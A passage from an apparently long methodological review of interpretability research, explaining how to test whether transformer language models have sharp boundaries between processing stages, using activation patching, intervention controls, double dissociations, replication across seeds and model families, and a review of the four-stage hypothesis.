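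An edit to an earlier token had to work in the first layers and fail in the last layers. The measured outcome was the model's top answer, which can change at one layer even if information moves over several. The result therefore shows where the information moves for one prompt, but doesn't show that the transition is sharp.

A second experiment used the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Zahedi and colleagues copied single vectors into it from the same prompt about Oakland, California. Copying the vector at the city's name changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying the vector at the last token changed it only from layer 25 on.

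This handoff came three layers later than the one in the Russia prompt, so its location depends on the question. The architecture fixes both ends of both curves, which makes the opposite pattern in the two tokens weaker evidence for a boundary than it looks. If the information passed straight from one token to the other, the curves would also have to change at about the same layer, which they did, although the architecture doesn't guarantee it. If the information had instead been held at a third token, such as "is" in a longer question, there would have been layers at which neither edit worked.

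Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, repeated the two-token design with a continuous outcome, using models that answer questions about images. In the cases they selected, a model chose correctly between "left" and "right" but switched to "behind" when that option was added. They patched the 24-layer InternVL2-1B by copying in vectors from a matched prompt, where the added option was an irrelevant word such as "violin", and measured how much of the correct answer's lost margin returned. Patching the added option's token restored the margin up to layer 12, while patching the last token restored it from layer 14 onward.

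They then measured how much of the effect passes through the last token. They repaired the option token at layer 12, which restored 82 per cent of the margin, and then reset the last token at layer 14 to its state in the failing run. This removed 64 per cent of the restored margin. More than a third of the effect therefore reached the answer by another route, so the handoff was less complete than the two-layer gap suggests. The result comes from one model and one case, with 30 matched prompts that were not used to choose the layers.

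*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses a design that avoids some of the fixed ends. Laubrock ran the same prompt, a text followed by a question about it, through versions of a model from before and after a stage of training, and exchanged vectors between them at chosen positions. Exchanging the text's vectors has no effect after the last layer, and almost none at the input if training has barely changed the embeddings, so any effect in between is informative. When the question was whether a person or an AI had written the text, the text's vectors contributed to the effect of training in the lower half of one of the two models tested. In both models, from about the middle upwards, only the positions after the text carried that effect.

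A handoff shows that information has moved, but the layers on both sides could be doing similar work on different tokens. To establish that it marks a new stage, a researcher also has to show that the layers above it treat the information differently. Zahedi and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. After the handoff, "Texas" was readable at the last token, but replacing it there with another state gave the new state's capital in at most 8 per cent of pairs. The same edit at the city's token, at layer 21, succeeded in 92 per cent of 40 pairs, with a 95 per cent interval of 82 to 100. In this prompt, the model no longer seems to turn states into capitals at the last token, although the edit could also have failed because it was badly chosen.

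### How an intervention can mislead

Interventions create combinations of vectors that the model never produces on its own. After a cross-task patch, the last token's vector comes from a sentiment question and every other vector from a multiple-choice question. Setting a vector to zero is even less natural. When Scott and colleagues zeroed activations one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-32B, one measure dropped suddenly at particular layers. They suggest numerical instability in the altered residual stream as one possible cause. Replacing a vector with an average, as Csordás and colleagues did, usually keeps its size realistic, but the average of many vectors may not resemble any of them.

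An edit can also fail because it is badly chosen. In a prompt that asked for opposites, Zahedi and colleagues used directions from the J-lens to replace "undue" with "rural", and the edit worked only at layers 18 to 20. That result alone is weak evidence for a boundary at either end of the range, because this kind of edit succeeded for only one word pair in 100 in this task, while copying the whole vector succeeded for 80 per cent. The edit failed before layer 18 because the J-lens did not represent the words well in earlier layers.

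Later layers can compensate for damage, which makes edits to lower layers look less important. Suppose that each layer in a 32-layer model repairs 5 per cent of any disturbance it receives. The share that reaches the output from an edit at layer l is

0.95^(32 − l)

About 21 per cent of the disturbance survives from an edit at layer 2, and 90 per cent from an edit at layer 30. If the answer changes only when more than half of the disturbance survives, edits will succeed only from layer 19 onwards. A boundary will then appear between layers 18 and 19, even though all the layers behave identically.

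Csordás and colleagues partly avoided this problem with another measure. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer and recorded how the later layer's update changed. They did not pass the change on to any other layer, so the layers in between could not compensate for it. For later tokens, they found a few strong links between particular pairs of layers, often far apart, instead of a single dividing line. If an effect is abrupt when the change can spread through the layers but gradual when measured this way, compensation may have produced the sharp boundary.

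Editing several layers at once increases the effect but makes it harder to locate. Suppose only layer 17 matters, and the researcher removes the MLP outputs of ten layers at a time, from five below layer l to four above it. Every window centred on layers 13 to 22 includes layer 17, so the profile shows a block of ten layers with two sharp edges, neither of them at layer 17. Copying a whole vector avoids this problem because one copy replaces everything that the lower layers wrote at that position. Where a single-layer edit is too weak, the researcher can vary the window size and see whether the edges move. Sia and colleagues compared their cumulative block with a version that blocked all attention in one layer at a time. In Llama 7B, blocking a layer around 15 to 18 harmed translation into French most, close to where the cumulative curve rose.

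### Controls for size, direction and layer

A random edit of equal size shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Size should be measured relative to the residual stream at that layer, because the stream usually grows with depth, which makes an edit of fixed length weaker. Ma and colleagues used this control on parts of the option token's vector. Correcting 200 selected values at layer 5 restored 66 per cent of the margin, compared with 12 per cent for 200 values chosen at random.

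A random direction is a weaker control than a vector from another prompt of the same kind. In a vector with 2,560 values, a random direction's cosine similarity to any particular direction is typically about 0.02, so changing the vector along it barely affects the information that the model uses. In the cross-task experiment, the researcher could instead copy a vector from a second multiple-choice question. The model should then answer with a letter whichever layer is patched. If it often answered with neither a letter nor a sentiment word, the patch would be causing general damage.

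The control should also match the tested components by layer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, scored attention heads by whether they combine information or preserve it. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most when they removed the heads that combine information, less when they removed random heads, and least when they removed the heads that preserve information. In the model they mapped, the combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers, so this order could reflect either the heads' function or their location. Removing random heads from the same layers as the combining heads would distinguish the two explanations.

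Running the edit in both directions can reveal a threshold. Ma and colleagues swapped the last token's whole vector between prompts that a model answered correctly with two options and wrongly with three. Averaged across models, copying from the correct prompt fully repaired the wrong answers by about 60 per cent of depth, while copying from the failing prompt began to spoil correct answers only at about 64 per cent. These points would be just over one layer apart in a 32-layer model, so the two directions roughly agree. But the repair was complete before the spoiling began, whereas a single switch would produce both effects at the same depth. The models gave the correct option an average probability of 0.83 with two options and 0.30 with three, so spoiling a correct answer required a larger change than repairing a wrong one, which might explain the gap.

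Control layers on each side show whether the change is concentrated at the proposed boundary. Suppose this boundary is between layers 18 and 22. The researcher patches those two layers and four others, and calculates R for each.

| Patched layer | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R with a boundary | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| R with an even rise | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

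In the first row, R rises by 0.77 across the proposed boundary and by no more than 0.05 across any other four-layer interval. In the second row, R rises by about the same amount across every interval. A researcher who tested only layers 10 and 30 would find a large difference in both cases.

The same bootstrap as before can estimate the uncertainty of the location, using whole patching curves instead of depth profiles. Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, so with 20 prompts, for example, the researcher should resample the prompts rather than the 380 ordered pairs they can form. An untrained copy of the model is a useful comparison because both ends of its patching curve are fixed in the same way. If its curve is as narrow as the trained model's, the narrowness doesn't come from training.

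### A double dissociation

A single edit may work only below layer 20 because later edits are smaller, because fewer layers remain to spread them, or because the architecture forces the effect to zero. The strongest design uses two edits, with edit A expected to matter only before the boundary and edit B only after it. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation* when one brain injury impairs speech but not memory and another does the reverse. Compensation that makes every lower-layer edit look weak cannot explain this pattern, because edit A has its effect in the lower layers.

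Zhang and colleagues use the term for a different kind of result. In the middle layers, their probes became better at reading an abstract rule and worse at reading the identity of the current token. They made no edits to test whether the model uses either kind of information.

The Dallas experiment comes closer to a double dissociation, since one edit worked only up to layer 24 and the other only from layer 25. But the two edits have opposite fixed ends, which almost guarantees this pattern. A convincing test needs two edits with the same fixed ends, so that any difference in where they work comes from the model.

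Edit B also can't work by adding a vector for the desired answer. When Zahedi and colleagues added the logit lens's direction for a capital city to the last token, that city became the top prediction for at least 90 per cent of items from layer 7 onwards. The residual stream carried the added vector up to the output. An edit meant to test a late stage can therefore succeed long before that stage begins. Edit B should instead interfere with what the late layers do, for example by blocking what they read.

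An extension of Sia and colleagues' experiment would meet both conditions. The researcher chooses a dividing layer k. Edit A blocks attention to the translation examples from every later position, and edit B does the same for the sentence to be translated. The researcher applies each edit once in the layers up to k and once in the layers above k. The following invented numbers illustrate a possible result for a 32-layer model that normally scores 30 BLEU and has a boundary at layer 14.

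| Text that the model can't read | BLEU lost when blocked in layers 1–14 | BLEU lost when blocked in layers 15–32 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 28 | 2 |
| Sentence to be translated | 2 | 25 |

Each unwanted effect is less than 10 per cent of the wanted effect of the same edit, which meets the limit that Sternberg suggested for brain imaging. Sia and colleagues measured something close to the right-hand column. Above the plateau, blocking the examples had almost no effect, while blocking the whole prompt did serious damage. Without measurements for the left-hand column, we cannot rule out that the model uses the sentence throughout and the examples only at first. That would be a change in one function rather than the replacement of one function by another.

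Repeating the test for every k shows how sharp the replacement is. Divide each loss by the loss from blocking the same text in all layers. Write A_low and A_high for the resulting shares when the examples are blocked up to layer k and above it, and B_low and B_high for the sentence. One possible score is

D(k) = (A_low − A_high) − (B_low − B_high)

D is 0 when k is at the bottom or top of the model, because the two brackets are equal there. It is also 0 everywhere if the model uses the two texts in the same way at every depth. With a clean boundary, D reaches 2 at the boundary and falls off on both sides. If the model instead uses the examples evenly through layers 1 to 20 and the sentence evenly through layers 9 to 32, and the losses add up across layers, D never exceeds 1.0. The height of the peak therefore shows how completely one function replaces the other.

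The losses will rarely add up exactly. If either half of the model can read the examples well enough on its own, A_low and A_high will both be near zero, and D will be low even if the model normally reads the examples only in the lower half. The researcher should report the four losses as well as D, and resample prompts to get an interval for each. Blocking an irrelevant passage of the same length estimates the loss from the disturbance alone.

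## Repeating the test across training seeds, model sizes and model families

A boundary can pass every test described so far and still exist in only one trained model. To find out how widely the claim holds, a researcher has to repeat the measurements on new prompts, training runs, model sizes and model families, because each kind of repetition rules out a different explanation.

| New element | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation that remains |
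|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The choice of text | An accident of one training run |
| Training seed | An accident of the initial weights or data order | Something specific to this size or recipe |
| Model size | Something specific to one depth | Something the family shares, such as its training data |
| Model family | A peculiarity of one design or data set | Something common to all transformers |

A faulty detector can survive all four, because researchers usually apply the same one each time.

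The researcher should also state in advance what would count as finding the same boundary again. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists several ways parts of two models can correspond. They may do the same job, sit at the same absolute or relative depth, emerge at the same point in training, or relate to other parts in the same way. If one run switches from assembling words to predicting at layer 8 and another at layer 14, the runs match in function but not in position. This would support the claim that the two functions exist, but not a claim about layer 8.

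### New prompts

Changing only the prompts can alter a result more than one might expect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied *circuits*, small sets of connections inside a model that account for a particular behaviour. They ran automated circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three tasks, including choosing a verb form that agrees with its noun. They compared circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

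The overlap index averaged 0.561 across bootstrap resamples of the prompts, 0.790 across newly generated prompts and 0.799 across paraphrased ones. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72 connections at an index of 0.561. Circuits from the Llama models varied more than those from GPT-2 Small. The circuits also varied with the method's settings, and in one Llama task changing two of them reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086.

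Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. With an index of 0.8, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 89 of them. None of the three averages they report exceeds 0.8.

The threshold doesn't apply directly to boundaries, which are coarser than circuits. If one connection in layer 5 replaces another in the same layer, the circuit changes but a boundary at layer 20 does not. A comparable rule might require the break to fall within the preset tolerance in at least 80 per cent of resamples.

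### Ten seeds at five sizes

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original runs, there are ten seeds per size and 50 runs in all. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints, including one from before training began.

Most runs at a given size learned in much the same way and reached similar accuracy. However, agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model stood out because their training loss spiked and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size.

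These results don't show whether a boundary stays at the same layer. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for properties such as part of speech, but each probe took a weighted average of all the layers as input.

To test for a boundary in these models, a researcher could use one 410M run to choose the measure, the prompts and the limits, then apply them unchanged to the other nine. Each run needs its own tuned lens or probes, because different runs can store the same information in different directions. The researcher would then estimate the boundary's layer and width separately for each run, instead of averaging the ten curves first, and combine the estimates using the two-level interval described earlier. Each run's checkpoint from before training provides a matching negative control.

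Excluding seeds 3 and 4 requires a rule stated in advance. It is reasonable to exclude them because of their loss spikes, but not because their boundary is in the wrong place. It is safest to report the results with and without them.

Some training runs could lack the boundary even if all ten tested runs have it. If only 74 per cent of all possible runs had the boundary, ten runs out of ten would still show it about 5 per cent of the time. Three runs out of three would show it about as often if only 37 per cent of all possible runs had it.

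The main limitation is that the three smallest models have only six layers each, so they are of little use for measuring a boundary only one or two layers wide. They can show whether a boundary moves when the vectors get longer but the number of layers stays the same. The 160M model has 12 layers and the 410M model has 24.

### Whether layers keep their roles across seeds

Overall patterns of similarity between layers seem to be stable across training seeds. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) compared CKA maps from three seeds of a 14-layer model with 254 million parameters, after training on 10 billion tokens. The maps correlated at 0.9955 on average, with a mean difference of 0.014 between corresponding entries. Three other versions of the model, which had first trained on symbolic data, also had correlations above 0.99 between seeds. They are a weaker test, because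 their seeds may have started from the same partly trained layers.

Two maps can have a correlation this high even if the boundary moves. Suppose that CKA in a 14-layer model falls by 0.05 for each layer of distance, and by another 0.05 if the two layers are on opposite sides of a boundary. If the boundary is after layer 7 in one run and after layer 8 in another, the two maps have a correlation of 0.994 and a mean absolute difference of 0.007. Most of the correlation comes from the decline with distance, which any residual network should show. To test whether the boundary stays in the same place, the researcher has to locate the edge of the block in each run.

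Individual components are less stable. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 designs of small GPT-style model, most of them 50 times each. They matched each attention head in one run with the head in the same layer of another run that had the most similar attention pattern. In an 8-layer model, the average similarity of these matches fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network, where several published boundaries also fall.

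When Bali and colleagues allowed matches in any layer, most heads still matched a head at a similar depth, but heads in the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer. The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads. Claims about a boundary therefore need more seeds if they are based on counting types of head than if they are based on the residual stream.

Trott found a similar shift in heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. The heads appeared around training step 1,000 in every run, but not always in the same layer. In the 14M model, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4. Reporting only an average layer of 3.5 would hide this split.

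A researcher cannot use the loss to pick out a typical run. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. The final losses all fell within a 5 per cent band, but after further training on a new task, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

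They traced much of the difference to the models' internal representations and found a related effect in Pythia-160M. Moving a weak run's vectors at layer 10 towards those of a strong run raised its accuracy on unseen two-step questions from 0.22 to 0.40. Doing the same at layer 2 helped no more than a control that used the weak run's own vectors. Two runs with the same loss can therefore differ in ways that affect later learning, and their boundaries may differ too.

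### Why related models are not independent repetitions

Models with the same training data and design share many possible causes of a boundary. For example, four sizes of Pythia were trained on the same text and have the same arrangement of layers, so a boundary in all four could come from the text or the arrangement.

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared profiles of the attention that related and unrelated models give to each token in the same documents, after removing the effect of position. Agreement averaged 0.97 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, 0.89 between sizes in the same family, and 0.76 between models with different makers, data and tokenizers. Even the unrelated models agreed fairly well, presumably because they all have to predict human language.

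Suppose that n models come from families of m models each, and that the boundary's relative depth has a correlation of ρ between members of the same family. For estimating the average, they are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.6, eight models from two families are worth 2.9. Adding four more sizes to each family raises this to only 3.1, while adding two new families of four raises it to 5.7.

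Comparisons between seeds need a similar correction. Ten runs form 45 pairs, but each run belongs to nine of them, so one unusual run affects a fifth of the comparisons. To account for this, *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) obtained its confidence intervals by repeating the analysis ten times, leaving out a different run each time.

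The boundary can also look sharper in one model family than in another. The transition that Cheng and Antonello found in OPT models was more gradual in Pythia.

### Three ways a boundary can move

If a boundary exists at several model sizes, its position in deeper models is a clue to its cause. The table shows where a boundary at layer 24 of a 32-layer model would fall in deeper models under three simple rules.

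| Rule | 36 layers | 64 layers | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count from the input | 24 | 24 | The early work needs a set number of layers |
| Fixed count from the output | 28 | 56 | The final work needs a set number of layers |
| Fixed relative depth | 27 | 48 | Both kinds of work spread over the extra layers |

The boundary could sit a fixed number of layers from the input, a fixed number from the output, or at a fixed relative depth. If we plot the boundary layer against the total number of layers, the slope is 0 under the first rule, 1 under the second, and equal to the relative depth, here 0.75, under the third. The last two rules would be hard to tell apart with a 36-layer model, so the depths tested should differ by at least a factor of two.

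Models with more layers usually also have longer vectors and more attention heads, and sometimes more training data. If the boundary appears at the same relative depth in models of different sizes, the detector can also be the cause, for example if it tends to place breaks near the middle.

### Three phases in eight models

Lombardo and colleagues measured how two proposed boundaries move in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. They trained a tuned lens for every layer and examined the correction it makes before reading off a prediction. The directions to which this correction responds most strongly indicate where the residual stream holds information about the next token. They kept the k strongest directions at each layer and compared them with those at the next:

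s_l = (1/k) Σ cos θ_r

Here θ_1 to θ_k are the angles between the two sets of directions. The score is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. In all eight models, the score rose in the early layers, stayed fairly level and then fell, which gave three phases.

In the early phase, *Seeding Multiplexing*, effective rank rises as updates add new directions. The share of positions where the tuned lens ranks the model's eventual choice first rises from about 20 per cent to about 35 per cent. In the middle phase, *Hoisting Overriding*, effective rank is roughly stable and the eventual choice pulls further ahead, though the ordinary logit lens still ranks it first at no more than about 10 per cent of positions. In the late phase, *Focal Convergence*, updates become up to ten times as long and concentrate in fewer directions, and the logit lens starts to catch up with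 the tuned lens.

| Phase | Average share of depth | Growth per added layer, Qwen2.5 | Growth per added layer, OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 19.8% | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59.0% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Focal Convergence | 21.2% | 0.00 | 0.11 |

By these figures, going from 32 to 64 layers in Qwen2.5 would add about 28 layers to the middle phase, four to the early phase and none to the late phase. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that deeper models use most of their extra layers to choose between candidate tokens, while the early and late phases stay roughly the same length.

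The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5 than for OLMo2. Each slope comes from only four models, and the reported fits imply wide intervals. For the early phase in OLMo2, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.40. This excludes zero, so the phase seems to lengthen with depth. It also includes 0.20, the slope expected if the phase always took up a fifth of the model. The boundary before the late phase has a slope of 0.88 in OLMo2, with an interval of about 0.61 to 1.15, so the late phase could start either a fixed number of layers before the output or at a fixed relative depth. In Qwen2.5 that slope is 1.00 with almost no scatter, as expected if the late phase starts a fixed number of layers before the output.

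### A detector that always finds two boundaries

The method for finding the boundaries always returns two. Lombardo and colleagues smoothed the profile, split it at the middle layer and drew a straight line between the ends of each half. They placed one boundary in each half, at the layer where the profile lies farthest from the line. Any curved profile has such a layer, even one without a corner. The method can't show that a model has no boundary, or that both boundaries lie in the same half.

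If the profile were a parabola, which rises and falls without a corner, the method would still place boundaries at about 25 and 75 per cent of depth in models of every size, giving slopes of 0.25 and 0.75. Both values lie within the OLMo2 intervals. The Qwen2.5 slopes differ from these values by more than the scatter would explain, so in that family the boundary positions do carry information about the models.

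Lombardo and colleagues checked that the profile has a single peak by fitting several smooth curves, which explained at least 90 per cent of the variation in most models. This supports the rise, plateau and fall, but it also means that curves without any break describe the profile well. The tuned lens's accuracy also changed continuously across both boundaries, and the study included no interventions. The three phases therefore describe the geometry but don't show an abrupt change of processing.

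### How the width changes with depth

Measuring the width of the transition at each model size can also show whether a boundary is sharp. A sharp boundary should stay one or two layers wide however deep the model is, while a gradual change should span more layers in deeper models because it takes up a roughly constant share of the depth.

A test on a shallow model can't distinguish a sharp boundary from a gradual ramp. A ramp that covers 10 per cent of depth is 1.2 layers wide in a 12-layer model, so it would pass a two-layer limit. It is 2.4 layers wide in a 24-layer model and 6.4 in a 64-layer model, so it would fail the same limit there. The limit should therefore stay at two layers in deeper models, because raising it in proportion to depth would let the ramp pass at every size.

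PolyPythias allows a first version of this test. That ramp would widen by 1.2 layers between the 160M and 410M models, while a sharp boundary would stay about the same width. If widths vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a layer, ten seeds at each size give a standard error of 0.22 layers for the difference, small enough to distinguish the ramp from a sharp boundary. Models with 48 or more layers would provide a stronger test, but researchers rarely have several seeds at that size.

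The researcher should also measure the width within single prompts, because averaging over steps at different depths can produce a curve that gets wider in deeper models, as a gradual change would. If every prompt has a perfect step and the steps' locations have a standard deviation of 5 per cent of depth, the average curve is about 4 layers wide in a 32-layer model and 8 in a 64-layer one.

Lombardo and colleagues report how the phases lengthen, but not the width of the transitions between them. Their smoothing widens even a perfect step, so a width that stayed constant in the smoothed profiles would not be evidence of sharpness.

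### Many similar layers that average their errors

Liu and colleagues offer a reason to expect stretching. They argue that most middle layers make similar contributions and that adding layers helps mainly by averaging out errors. Suppose that each of L layers supplies 1/L of an estimate, with an independent error of typical size ε. The combined error is

(1/L) × √L × ε = ε/√L

Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of this error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth is proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers.

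Liu and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for depth, vector length and training data to about 200 results from Chinchilla, a set of language models trained to study the effects of scale. The depth term fell as 1/L^α, where L is the number of layers and α was estimated at 1.2 ± 0.3. If the layers instead followed one smooth process in ever smaller steps, the theory predicts an exponent of 3 after full training. Small test networks with 6 to 48 layers produced an exponent of about 3 when they imitated a smooth process and about 1 when they imitated an irregular one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the 1/L pattern.

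Averaging is compatible with stages, because extra layers could enlarge existing groups without creating new ones, much as the middle phase grows in Qwen2.5. For example, Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the landmark's name and restored one vector at a time. Restoring a vector helped the model recover "Seattle" if the vector was at the landmark's name in an earlier group of layers or at the end of the prompt in a later group. The architecture partly guarantees this order, as it does in other patching experiments, so the example is weak evidence for two stages.

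It is harder to explain how the transition from one group of layers to the next could happen within two layers. The middle layers of deeper Pythia models rotate the residual stream by smaller angles, so a change that needs a fixed total rotation will take about twice as many layers in a model twice as deep. For the boundary to stay sharp, a few middle layers would have to keep making large updates while the layers around them made smaller ones.

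The average angles show no such updates in the middle layers, but a switch confined to a few directions would barely affect them because they describe the whole vector. To test for such a switch, a researcher can identify the directions that change at the proposed boundary in one model, find their counterparts in a deeper model, and check whether the update along them is still concentrated in one or two layers.

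## Combining the evidence and judging a published claim

Few studies include every test described so far, so a reader must work out which explanations the missing tests leave open. The table lists eight rivals to the claim that transformers learn a sharp boundary between stages. "Yes" means that passing the test rules out the rival, "partly" that it makes the rival less likely, and "no" that the claim would usually pass even if the rival were true.

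| Rival explanation | Narrow width | Untrained models and surrogates | Second tool, dominant tokens left out | Two edits | New seeds | New sizes and families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual ramp | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Steps at different layers in different prompts | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Jump created by the lens, probe or threshold | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
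| Drift that a search has turned into a break | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| One-layer event in a few tokens | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Same work, stored in a new form | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Accident of one training run | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Peculiarity of one design or data set | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The width test uses the average curve of a continuous score and requires the whole interval to lie below two layers. The two-edit test is the double dissociation and uses the same fixed ends for both edits.

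A massive activation can pass several of these tests. It can form within a single layer, so the apparent boundary is narrow, and it forms during training, so an untrained model doesn't show it. The researcher can expose it only by leaving out the affected token.

A change in how the model stores information is even harder to rule out. Suppose layer 20 moves the model's current prediction into directions the unembedding can read, while the layers on both sides keep refining that prediction in the same way. Logit lens results would jump at layer 20, and a CKA map would show an edge there. A tuned lens might correct for the change in representation, but only an intervention can test whether the layers before and after layer 20 perform different computations.

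### Which tests are necessary

The field has no accepted standard for combining these tests, but the table suggests one. If any of the first six rival explanations is true, the tested model has no sharp boundary between stages. A claim that it has one therefore needs all of the first four tests, because each is the only test that fully rules out at least one of those six explanations. Together, these tests require a bounded width, controls (including the removal of dominant tokens), and an intervention whose effect changes in kind at the boundary.

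The last two rival explanations are compatible with a boundary in the model tested, since a boundary that arose by accident in one training run is still a boundary. Repeating the test on other seeds, sizes and families can therefore extend the claim to more models, but it doesn't replace a missing width estimate or intervention. A claim about a training recipe requires new seeds, and one about transformers in general requires new families.

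By this standard, agreement between two readouts is not enough. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) measured how similar the vectors just before the answer were across different word problems. It marked a boundary wherever the similarity fell by at least 0.025 in one layer and the fall stood out statistically, which happened at layers 22, 36, 40 and 80. The results of probes for the vectors' content also changed at layers 22, 40 and 80, and the paper stresses that the two methods share no parameters.

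A strength of the rule is that it could have returned no boundary. But both methods read the same vectors, so a change in how the model stores the problem at layer 22 could affect both even if the processing stayed the same. A drop of 0.025 may also be a small part of the total change, in which case the profile could contain a real step and still be mostly gradual. The same pattern appeared in a second set of word problems, which extends the claim to new prompts but doesn't rule out either alternative.

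### Weak points of this standard

Requiring a boundary to pass every test will reject some real boundaries. If a real boundary has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the four necessary tests, and the results are independent, it passes all four only 41 per cent of the time. A failed test should therefore usually count as "not shown" rather than "refuted". The main exception is a width interval that lies entirely above the limit, which refutes the claim that the boundary is sharp.

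The two-layer limit can also be too strict for a real division of labour. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained transformers on text from an artificial grammar, so the levels of structure in the data were known. The models learned these levels in stages. When a model had as many layers as the grammar had levels, the best possible prediction for stage k was readable after layer k. In models with 6 and 12 layers, the prediction for the third stage needed more layers than the one for the second. A deeper model may therefore spread one level of a strictly hierarchical task over several layers. The grammar is a useful positive control because it shows how wide a transition can be even when the task has discrete parts.

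It is tempting to add up the tests that a claim has passed, but a total would be misleading. Suppose that a sharp boundary, a ramp and a one-token event are equally likely at the start. A narrow width has a probability of 0.8 under either a sharp boundary or a one-token event, and 0.01 under a ramp. After a narrow result, the probability of a sharp boundary is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.01) = 0.497

Further width tests can't raise the probability of a sharp boundary above one half, because a one-token event is just as likely to pass them. A test that leaves out the first token can. If the step has a 0.8 probability of remaining under a sharp boundary or a ramp, and 0.05 under a one-token event, then finding that it remains raises the probability of a sharp boundary to 0.93. Counting passed tests would give one point each to a second width test and a test without the first token, although only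 the test without the first token changes the conclusion.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes a similar view of interpretability claims in general. It proposes five dimensions: attribution faithfulness (whether importance scores match the effects of interventions), completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. It asks researchers to report all five, including unfavourable results. It concedes that its thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that other metrics may suit some cases better. The same caveats apply to the two-layer limit. None of the five measures how abruptly something changes with depth, so a boundary claim also needs the width test.

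### The four-stage hypothesis

The four-stage hypothesis of Lad and colleagues is worth judging in full because many later papers build on it. They began with 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and ran them on one million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. In one experiment they deleted a single layer, and in the other they swapped two neighbouring layers, each time comparing the output with that of the intact model. They later added three Qwen2.5 and two Llama 3.2 models, for a total of 16.

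Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers in transformers, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their top predictions, but the damage depended heavily on the layers' depth. Without its first layer, a model spread its predictions over many tokens instead of repeating one. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, while GPT-2 kept most of its predictions. Both edits did little harm in the middle layers, where swapping did less than deleting. Lad and colleagues combined this pattern with other measurements to propose four stages of processing.

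| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer is catastrophic, and early attention concentrates on the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features from the context | Probe accuracy for word meaning rises towards the middle, while the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
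| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear, and the logit lens moves towards the final prediction |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the entropy of the logit-lens prediction falls |

*Suppression neurons* are MLP units whose output weights lower the probability of particular tokens. The name "detokenization" refers to words that the model receives in pieces, such as "Libertarian", which may arrive as "Libert" and "arian". Earlier researchers had found neurons that respond to the whole word.

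### How the wording changed

The first version, from June 2024, hypothesised "four universal stages of inference". It described a "phase transition" at the start of the model's second half, and its abstract placed the final sharpening in the last layer. The abstract of the 2024 workshop paper by Lad and colleagues also used the word "universal", based on eight models.

In the first version, Lad and colleagues also cautioned that "the boundaries between stages are fuzzy" and that several stages can occur at once. They added that the stages describe aggregate patterns and that particular kinds of token probably deviate from these patterns.

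A later revision calls the stages a "four-stage framework", describes the boundaries as approximate and places most of the suppression neurons in the final few layers. The abstract of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, as published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses the word "hypothesis" again, renames the last stage "residual calibration" and reports that the stages were observed "across diverse model families and sizes". The abstract no longer includes "universal" or "phase transition", so the claim became more modest as the number of models grew.

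### The hypothesis against the tests

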